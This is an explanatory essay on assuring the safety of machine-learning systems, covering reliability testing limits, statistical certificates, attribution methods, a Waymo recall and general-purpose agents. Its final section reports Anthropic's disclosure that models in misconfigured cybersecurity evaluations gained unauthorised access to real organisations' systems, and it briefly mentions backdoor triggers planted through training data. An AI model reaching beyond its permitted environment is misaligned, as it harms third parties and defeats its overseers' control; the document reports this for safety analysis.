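In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained in detail why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, a point several others had already made. They considered a flight computer whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Burton's collision target is much less strict, since at 50 km/h it allows one collision in 77,000 hours, about 130,000 times the failure rate allowed for the flight computer.

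Engineers might try to shorten the test with a reliability growth model, which fits a trend to the failure rates of successive versions and predicts the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the removal of the first bug to under 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight computer's target corresponds to about three failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after the removal of 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

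*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for industry, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The problem is worse in one respect for learned systems, because they lack the trace from requirement to code that supports the assurance case for conventional software.

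### Weighting by the operational profile

A passed test normally counts as one success. It would be stronger evidence if an engineer could show that the system also handles all similar inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a reliability model on this idea. The model combines evidence about how the system handles small changes to an input with the operational profile, which describes how likely different inputs are in use.

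The model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, the engineers estimate what share of its inputs the network misclassifies, and how often the system will receive an input from that cell. The result is the probability of misclassification per random input:

$$\text{pmi} = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability of cell $i$ in use and $\lambda_i$ is the share of misclassified inputs in it. Take three invented cells with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, in which the network misclassifies 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% of inputs. The total is 0.038%, and more than half of it comes from the rarest cell. If that cell occurs in 3% of cases instead of 1%, at the expense of the most common one, the total doubles to 0.078%.

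Earlier robustness checks mostly tested whether any harmful change to an input exists. Dong and colleagues measure how common such changes are, because a realistic network will always have a few and every practical application tolerates some risk. They tried their methods on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases.

The calculation requires the correct label for every input in a cell, but a person has labelled only one or two of them. Engineers therefore assume that all the inputs in a cell share a label. This is reasonable if the cells are small enough, because changing a few pixels slightly does not add or remove a pedestrian. But there are far too many small cells to test them all. Even if engineers only split each of the six million values in a colour image into high and low, the number of cells has more than 1.8 million digits. They have to compress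 the images into a few features or sample a tiny fraction of the cells, and then assume that whatever they leave out is unimportant.

### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that regulators could require before a system goes on sale. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then runs two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the model's internals.

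RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one image, for example by adding glare. It records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy and checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them first if necessary. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often an alteration would push confidence in a wrong answer over a threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1.

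For an emergency braking system, Levy and Perl adopt the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They present the case as a proof of concept and report no measurements for it. Nor do they calculate the number of images, though they note that Hoeffding's inequality makes this possible in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives

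$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

Testing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. Even under the zero-failure rule, this confidence level requires 4.6 billion trials. Both figures are for a target of one failure in a billion images. A camera delivers 108,000 images an hour, so the hourly target is stricter still unless most errors are harmless.

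RoMA uses a normal curve to calculate a tiny probability from a modest sample. On that curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 rarely contains a value beyond four. Checking the sample can therefore confirm that the curve fits near the middle while leaving the tail, where the rare failures lie, untested. In a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1 percentage point of exact results. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of that size is ten million times the aviation target.

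The certificate also applies only within its input range, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs, and any material update or change of domain requires a new one. gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph. The certificate could still be useful for a claim such as "moderate glare changes fewer than one correct answer in 1,000", with a separate estimate for the pedestrians the network misses without any glare.

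### When doubts about the evidence outweigh chance

All these methods quantify the uncertainty that comes from testing a random sample. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes this sampling uncertainty, which a confidence interval measures, from doubt about whether the evidence is valid and doubt about whether anyone understands the structure that produces the data. A larger test reduces only the sampling uncertainty.

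Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to include some of these doubts in the estimate. In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. For $r$ passes and $s$ failures, the usual rule is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The estimated probability is $b + au$, where $b$ is belief, $u$ is uncertainty and $a$ is the base rate, the probability one would assume without evidence. If engineers distrust the evidence, they move part of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty.

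In their example, a model passes 39,800 tests and fails 200. Its measured recall, the share of the objects present that it finds, is 99.5%. The sampling error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{40{,}000}} \approx 0.0007$$

or about 0.07 percentage points. Once Burton and colleagues allow for doubts about the labels and about how representative the data are, the estimate drops to 98.76%, and its lower confidence bound falls below the target. The drop of 0.74 points is more than ten times the sampling error. Four times as many tests would halve the sampling error and leave the drop where it was.

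A simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the effect. With a base rate of one half, discounting all the evidence by 1.5% is enough to lower the estimate to about 98.76%. The uncertainty $u$ rises from 0.00005 to 0.015, the value it would have after about 130 fully trusted tests. In this calculus, a slight doubt about 40,000 tests can remove nearly all the precision they provided.

The 1.5% would usually come from expert judgement, and a team under pressure to release a product could choose a smaller number. But the team can measure some of the doubt by having a second group of annotators relabel 1,000 of the images. If 1% of the original labels were wrong, the full test would contain about 400 wrong labels, twice the number of failures it recorded, and the team would know that correcting labels would help more than collecting images.

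Chance can still dominate in a small test, so the same measured recall can mean quite different things depending on the test behind it. The German research organisation Fraunhofer describes a model with a measured recall of 98%. Uncertainty in the measurement lowers the conservative estimate to 96%, and doubts about the model's calibration lower it by only one more point. In the underlying paper, *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton therefore object to judging safety requirements by single figures.

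### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so a team could learn from them much sooner. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record, provides the mathematics. Suppose engineers record every occasion on which a car comes within one second of a collision, and let $y$ be the amount by which the remaining time fell short of that second. A collision corresponds to $y = 1$. For a sufficiently extreme threshold and under fairly general conditions, the chance that a near miss is worse than $y$ is approximately

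$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how severe a typical near miss is, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as severity increases. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

As an invented example, let a near miss occur every 1,000 km, with $\sigma$ equal to 0.12 seconds. The predicted distance between collisions depends enormously on the shape:

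| Shape $\xi$ | Predicted distance per collision |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60 billion km |
| 0 | 4.2 million km |
| 0.1 | 430,000 km |

After 400,000 km the team would have about 400 near misses, enough to estimate $\xi$ to within roughly 0.1. All three rows would still be compatible with the data. To estimate $\xi$ to within 0.02, the team would need 10,000 near misses and 10 million km of driving, nearly the distance of the direct test.

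A more basic worry is that near misses and collisions may have different causes. If most near misses happen because the car detects a pedestrian and brakes a little late, their distribution describes late braking. Cases in which the car never detects the pedestrian belong to a different population, and the car may hit her at full speed without a series of increasingly close calls beforehand. Near misses are good evidence about collisions that develop in the same way, so a team has to establish from the causal chain that the two develop alike before it extrapolates.

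### Redundant channels

The largest promised reduction in testing comes from redundancy. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They test the components and calculate how their errors combine, rather than building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by test drives alone, which they call the "Approval Trap".

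Their introductory example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the calculation adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

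$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the whole system as a black box would require about 100,000 successful stops to give the same estimate. Werling and colleagues therefore put the reduction in testing at a factor of 100.

The saving depends entirely on how the sensors fail together. Let $c$ be the probability that some common cause, such as heavy spray, blinds two of them at once. The system's failure rate is then roughly

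$$c + 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

If $c$ is one in 2,000, the true rate is about 46 times the calculated one, but there is a 61% chance of seeing no joint miss in 1,000 encounters. Even if none of the recorded misses coincided, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that $c$ is below 0.3%, which is about 270 times the calculated rate. To show directly that $c$ is below one in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 encounters without a joint miss, which would eliminate the saving.

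Butler and Finelli had made this argument about software. Three separately written versions of a program, each with a failure probability of one in a million per run, would together fail about once in 100 million hours if they ran every second and failed independently. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding errors than independent failures would produce. Those programs had fairly high failure rates, and an experiment on very reliable ones would record too few joint failures to show whether they fail independently.

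A camera and a radar differ more than two programs written to the same specification, so there is better reason to expect them to fail independently. But the networks that process their data can share weaknesses unrelated to the sensors' physics. If the same annotators labelled the training data for all three sensors and skipped people sitting on kerbs, all three networks may fail to detect the same person.

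Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. They warn that a simple model can mislead when several probabilities depend on a common variable, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. The system's design can also reduce dependence. Their illustrative specification for a traffic-jam system requires the driver to take over when it rains, which removes one of the most obvious common causes.

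Knowing the causes can also recover much of the lost saving. Suppose two sensors fail together only in heavy spray, and spray occurs in 1% of encounters. To show that $c$ is below one in 100,000 overall, the team has to show that joint misses are rarer than one in 1,000 in spray. That takes 3,000 encounters on a wet track instead of 300,000 on ordinary roads. This relies on the causal assumption that only spray makes both sensors fail at once, which the 3,000 encounters cannot test because they all take place in spray.

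## Attributing an outcome to inputs, training data, components or people

Engineers cannot work out from a failure rate what they should repair. For that they need attribution, which means assigning an outcome, or shares of it, to whatever brought it about. The word covers at least four questions. Suppose a driverless car hits a man in a black coat at dusk:

| Question | Possible answer | Decision it serves |
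|---|---|---|
| Which features of the input moved this output? | The dark coat lowered the detector's score | Whether the detector relies on something it should ignore |
| Which training examples shaped the output? | Images in which annotators skipped people in dark clothes | Which images to relabel, remove or collect |
| Which change made performance worse? | A new make of camera | Whether to reverse the change, retrain the model or restrict its use |
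| Which component or person caused the accident? | The planning software braked too late | What to repair before the car drives again, and who is responsible |

The same car accident could be correctly attributed to the image, the training set, the operating conditions and one part of the car. To check each attribution, an engineer would have to change that factor. A heat map of the image therefore cannot show that the planning software was at fault, and a list of bad training images does not show that correcting them would have prevented the collision.

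### Crediting the inputs

One of the most popular ways to credit input features uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The features "join" one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in the model's expected output when it joins. Because the change can depend on who joined earlier, the method averages over every possible order:

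$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_R \big[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $R$ is one order in which the features can join, and $S^R$ is the set of features that join before feature $i$ in that order. The function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

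The formula does not specify how to treat features that have not joined yet. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters, using a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Let $x_1$ be a car's rain sensor and $x_2$ a signal that the wipers are on. Each is 1 with probability 0.5, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features.

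The interventional definition fills in a missing feature with random values from the data, whatever the known features are. The conditional definition uses only values that occur together with the known features. The two differ when the wiper signal alone is known:

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
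| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional definition, adding the rain sensor $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order, and adding the wiper signal $x_2$ never changes it, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional definition, whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

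The interventional credits describe the model. If the wiper signal failed, the output would stay the same, as the signal's credit of 0 suggests. The conditional credits describe the data, in which the wiper signal predicts the output as well as the rain sensor does. An engineer who took the conditional credit of 0.25 to mean that the model depends on the wiper signal might install a backup for it, which would have no effect on the output.

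Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional definition because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships outside the computer. But this definition requires running the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a dry sensor with the wipers on, and a network's output for such an input may be arbitrary. For this reason, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional definition in risk management.

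In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

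An assurance case concerns a particular model, so the interventional definition usually suits it better, but the conditional one can help find proxies. Chen and colleagues built a mortality model that did not use body-mass index, and the index still received credit under the conditional definition because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. A hospital could check in the same way whether a model indirectly reflects a characteristic that its developers removed.

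Neither definition gives the effect of rain itself. Rain would change the sensor and the wipers together, and calculating its effect requires a structural causal model of the car and its surroundings. Crediting groups of features, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes for networks built for the purpose, can avoid part of the ambiguity. In the example, the sensor and the wiper signal together get 0.5 under either definition.

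### What a credit of zero leaves open

Even with the right definition, a credit may not show an engineer how the score would change if the input changed. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the brightness of the image, and is 0.8 both for the present image and on average over all images. The credits must add up to the difference between the present score and the average, so the credit for brightness is zero. Yet the score might fall to 0.3 if the image were slightly darker, as long as higher scores for other images kept the average at 0.8.

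*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Two popular methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

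The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the engineer is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. This second condition holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for purely linear models.

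Suppose an engineer wants to use the credit to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with brightness and one that falls. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the credit can guarantee a better combination than guessing. The proof constructs two models, one for each of the two ways of behaving near the present image. Further away, the models differ by just enough to receive the same credit.

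This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the given input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

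These failures matter because people draw conclusions from small attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

One way to attribute an outcome to an input is to define the question precisely and test it directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, an engineer can vary the watermark and run the model. This works only if the limit on how fast the output can change is known, since otherwise the model could respond only to a very narrow range of values that the test misses. If a watermark covers ten pixels and the output can change no faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output from a 5% change in the pixels. The test would find a real dependence over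 90% of the time and never report a false one.

The number of runs needed to test every combination of features grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test every pattern of pixels. But most safety questions concern a few meaningful changes, such as swapping the letters on a chest X-ray. An attribution method can suggest which changes to try, and the results of testing them directly can go into the assurance case.

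### Weaknesses that test data do not activate

A model can also depend on an input that never varies in the tests. For example, two otherwise identical pedestrian detectors might receive a signal when the lens heater is on. The first ignores it, but the second gives pedestrians a much lower score when the signal is present. If the developers run all their tests in summer with the heater off, both detectors give the same outputs and so have the same accuracy and calibration, but the second will start missing pedestrians when the heater comes on in winter.

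*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) presents a theorem about two kinds of certificate. Prediction-side certificates, such as accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, can be calculated from the inputs, correct answers and outputs in the certification data. Explanation certificates use the model's structure, for example its gradient with respect to each input. According to the theorem, two models can agree on every prediction-side certificate but differ by any chosen amount in their explanation certificates, and one can be far less accurate than the other after deployment.

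The signal does not have to be completely absent from the tests. When Shakhovska and colleagues let the hidden input vary slightly, the difference in coverage stayed below 0.005 while the difference in the explanation measure stayed near 0.4. They conclude that certifying a closed model against this kind of failure before deployment requires structural access. They suggest auditing the model at the supplier or depositing its weights with a third party.

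That conclusion is too strong if testers can choose their own inputs. The theorem covers only certificates based on the certification distribution, in which the heater is always off. A tester who thinks of the heater can switch the signal on and see the score drop without access to the weights. But a tester could try inputs for years without finding a hidden trigger made of many pixels, such as one an attacker planted through the training data.

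Even with access to a model's structure, testers can miss a hidden dependence. The second detector might respond only when the heater signal exceeds one half. Its gradient with respect to that signal would then be zero whenever the heater is off, so a certificate based on gradients in the summer data would not reveal the weakness. Access to the structure gives testers more ways to find such a dependence, but they also need a trusted reference to show that it is harmful, because a strong response to an input can be correct.

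### Tracing an output to training data

If a detector misses people in black coats, its developers may want to know which training images are responsible. The direct approach is to remove an image, retrain the network and see whether the output changes. Doing this for each of a million images would take a million training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example $z$ and an output of interest $z'$, the estimated influence is

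$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the model's parameters. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts the push into a movement. The gradient $\nabla L(z')$ converts the movement into a change in the output's loss.

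Suppose a model with a single parameter predicts a braking distance by averaging ten measurements, nine of 10 metres and one of 20 metres, so it predicts 11 metres. If the developers remove the 20-metre measurement and recalculate, the prediction drops to 10 metres. An influence function approximates this result as 10.1 metres, because it extrapolates from the effect of a tiny reduction in the measurement's weight instead of removing the measurement completely.

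The approximation is harder to justify for deep networks. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Removing an example and retraining can also give different results depending on the random seed, so the effect being approximated is uncertain.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the way influence functions are defined, since a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

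Two recent studies used cases where the right answer was at least partly known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. For outputs that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, influence functions scored at most 35%.

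Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how the model learned. The model trained on Wikipedia knew about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. When it was retrained without the sentences linking each fact's two names, and without many that mentioned only one, it failed on just 261 of those facts. The others did not depend on the removed sentences alone.

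Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that it could have learned them only from their documents. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. Documents that merely resembled the question reduced its success to almost nothing.

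They traced part of the problem to the usual loss. If the model already predicts a word with probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The gradient for a word shrinks as the model learns to predict it. At 99% confidence, the gradient is a hundredth of its full size, even if the word states the fact in question. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, though mainly on artificial facts. Yu and colleagues also found better results in retraining tests on another benchmark.

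A more exact method differentiates through the whole training process to calculate how the output would change with each training example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the method's predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect. However, *MAGIC* (2025), which introduced the method, notes that it works only for sufficiently smooth training procedures and needs a forward and backward pass through training for every output it explains. A developer could do this for one serious accident involving a small detector, but it would be impractical for every missed detection.

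Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which images to inspect. Before developers claim in an assurance case that a batch of images caused the misses, they should correct the whole batch, retrain several times and measure the misses again. Removing images one at a time could wrongly suggest that none of them contributed, because if the network learned the same mistake from 50 near-copies, it would still learn it from the other 49.

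### Dividing a drop in performance

When a failure rate rises, engineers need to know which change caused it. In the earlier rain example, a detector's failure rate rose from 0.195% to 0.67% when the share of rainy scenes went from 5% to 30%. Suppose the carmaker also fitted a cheaper camera at the same time, which raised the failure rate in rain from 2% to 3%. The overall rate would then have risen to 0.97%.

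| Rainy scenes | Camera | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Old | 0.195% |
| 30% | Old | 0.67% |
| 5% | New | 0.245% |
| 30% | New | 0.97% |

The rate rose by 0.775 percentage points. The extra rain added 0.475 points if it came first and 0.725 if it came after the camera, an average of 0.6. The camera added 0.05 points if it came first and 0.30 if it came after the rain, an average of 0.175. These averages are Shapley values with changes, instead of input features, as the players, and they add up to the whole rise.

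Because the cars are already in the rainy region, refitting the old camera would reduce the failure rate from 0.97% to 0.67%, or by 0.30 points. The camera's Shapley share is only 0.175 points, so a team that compared the price of the old camera with that share would undervalue the repair by over 40%. Shares are useful for describing what happened, but deciding on a repair requires knowing its effect under present conditions.

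To make such a calculation for a real system, engineers need to know which parts could have changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal map of the system and its surroundings. The mechanism of each variable on the map is the way it depends on its direct causes. If a variable has no causes on the map, as with the weather, its mechanism is its distribution. When a variable shifts, either its mechanism has changed or a shift in one of its causes has reached it.

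Their example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and chooses offers to keep them. When the ranking of the offers shifts, the engineers work through the map in three stages:

1. They find the subsystem where the shift began, which also determines which team should investigate.
2. Within that subsystem, they look for a changed component, such as a failed job or a fault in reading the activity logs.
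3. If they find no internal fault, they check whether something outside, such as a service outage, explains the shift.

The remedy depends on which cause is found. As with the hospital models described earlier, retraining suits a lasting change in people's habits but does not repair a faulty data feed. After a brief outage, the best response may be to wait.

Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps on a running system, and they mainly study shifts in data. To divide a drop in performance among its causes, engineers would also need the correct answers for recent cases. The method requires detailed records from every stage, and sometimes it doesn't identify a cause. A missing variable can also make the attribution wrong. If rain in the new region is both heavier and more frequent, but the map records only whether it rained, the calculation will attribute failures to the new camera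 that the old one would also have had.

### Two causes that are each enough

For a single accident, courts and investigators often begin with the but-for test, under which an event was a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a car's detector missed a pedestrian and everything else worked, the car would have stopped had the detector registered the pedestrian, so the miss was a cause.

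The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose a car hit a pedestrian after its detector missed her and its brakes also failed. The car would still have hit her if only the detector had worked, because it could not brake, or if only the brakes had worked, because they would not have been applied. According to the test, neither fault was a cause, so the suppliers of the detector and the brakes could each use it to deny responsibility.

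One solution is to ask whether a fault was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the harm. The missed detection passes this version of the test because it was enough for a collision when combined with the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and speed and position alone were not. The brake failure passes for the same reason. Shapley values would give each fault half the credit, but repairing only one of them would have made no difference in this situation, so the equal split does not mean that one repair would have halved the risk.

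The but-for test also identifies too many causes. It counts the passenger who ordered the taxi as a cause, because the car would not have been on that street otherwise. To hold a person responsible, investigators must identify a duty that the person failed to meet, such as an engineer's duty to run the required tests before approving an update. An assurance case can help if it records who approved each assumption and who had to check that it still held.

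### The construction-zone recall

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The recall involved two possible causes. According to the amended report NHTSA published, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs in April, drove past them and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. In the Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

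Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It had imposed new restrictions until it could identify the root causes. It may have identified them, but the first and amended filings describe the defect in the same words.

Recorded data could distinguish between the possible explanations. Engineers would first check whether the software had detected a construction zone before each car passed the cones, and with what confidence. They would also check whether the car was avoiding another hazard. If not, wrong priorities are an unlikely explanation.

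They could then replay each event in simulation with one function corrected at a time. In one replay, they would supply the correct location of the construction zone. In another, they would leave the recognition as it was and correct the priorities. The two results together distinguish four cases:

| What went wrong | Zone supplied | Priorities corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | Car stays out | Car enters |
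| Priorities only | Car enters | Car stays out |
| Both, and each was enough | Car enters | Car enters |
| Both, and neither was enough | Car stays out | Car stays out |

In the third case, the software did not recognise the zone and would have driven in even if it had. Neither function would count as a cause under the but-for test, because only a replay with both corrected would keep the car out. The last case could arise if the software recognised the zone with low confidence and gave it slightly too little weight, so that correcting either fault would have been enough. Waymo's "and" covers both cases, although the third requires two repairs and the last only one.

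A replay is most reliable for the recognition software, which engineers can run again on the original sensor data. It is less reliable once the simulated car moves differently from the real one, because other drivers might then have reacted differently. A few seconds of simulation may be enough to show whether a car crosses a line of cones, which would limit this problem.

The choice of remedy matters because each one has a drawback. A car that recognises construction zones more readily will also detect some that do not exist, and may slow down for them in fast traffic. A car that gives construction zones more priority may be less likely to swerve into a closed lane when that is the safest way to avoid a crash. If recognition was the only fault, changing the priorities adds that risk without preventing any of the May events.

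In the first filing, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. The new software changed what the cars recognise and what they prioritise. The cars also slow down when they detect they may be in a construction zone, and remote staff can help more if a car enters one. Covering every possibility was sensible for a fleet about to return to the freeway. But unless Waymo tested the changes separately, it cannot tell which of them its safety argument depends on, and a later update could weaken that change without anyone realising.

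The November recall also concerns closed lanes. If Waymo kept the recordings from May, it can replay the old and new events on the current software and find out whether the same function failed again.

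## General-purpose models and agents without a fixed domain

A general-purpose language model has no fixed task. Engineers can replay a robotaxi's mistakes because they know what the car was supposed to do, but a language model's developer sells it for drafting letters, writing software, answering medical questions and many other uses that the company has not anticipated. With tools such as a web browser or access to a payment system, the model becomes an agent that can act as well as produce text. This range of uses and actions makes all five premises of an assurance argument harder to establish.

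### An operating domain for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains from cars to general-purpose models. An operational design domain states the conditions for which engineers design a system. She argued that without one, a model has too many applications, and so too many risks, for anyone to evaluate. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. A developer whose model will serve many fields should therefore assess its risks separately for each intended use.

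Khlaaf describes a domain by five categories: the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at stake. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patient records. The people involved include doctors and patients, a summary could cause harm by omitting an allergy, and patients whose notes are partly in another language may be at greater risk. Assessors estimate the severity and probability of each hazard. Khlaaf does not specify how to estimate the probability, which is also the hardest part of the safety contract for cars.

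These categories help an assessor find hazards, but a program could not check most of them before each answer. A car can measure rainfall, but a text box accepts any request, so a doctor can ask the summariser for legal advice. A copy of the paper posted in June 2026 is still dated 2023 and has no separate category for the tools through which a model acts. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, covers tool use better. One of its seven risk domains includes agents that choose the wrong tool or attempt an unauthorised action with no attacker involved. The framework also requires a named person to own the decision about each risk.

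### A test boundary that did not exist

The scope of an agent includes everything its tools can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had misjudged this scope in some of its own safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran it. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

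The first incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it normally adds to released models in order to measure what the models could do. That was acceptable only if every computer the models could reach belonged to the exercise. In the safety contract, the assumption $A$ was false, so nothing the models did could breach the contract, although real organisations came to harm. The flooded streets in Atlanta raised the same problem, but this assumption was much easier to check than the weather. Anthropic lists a careful check of all routes to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

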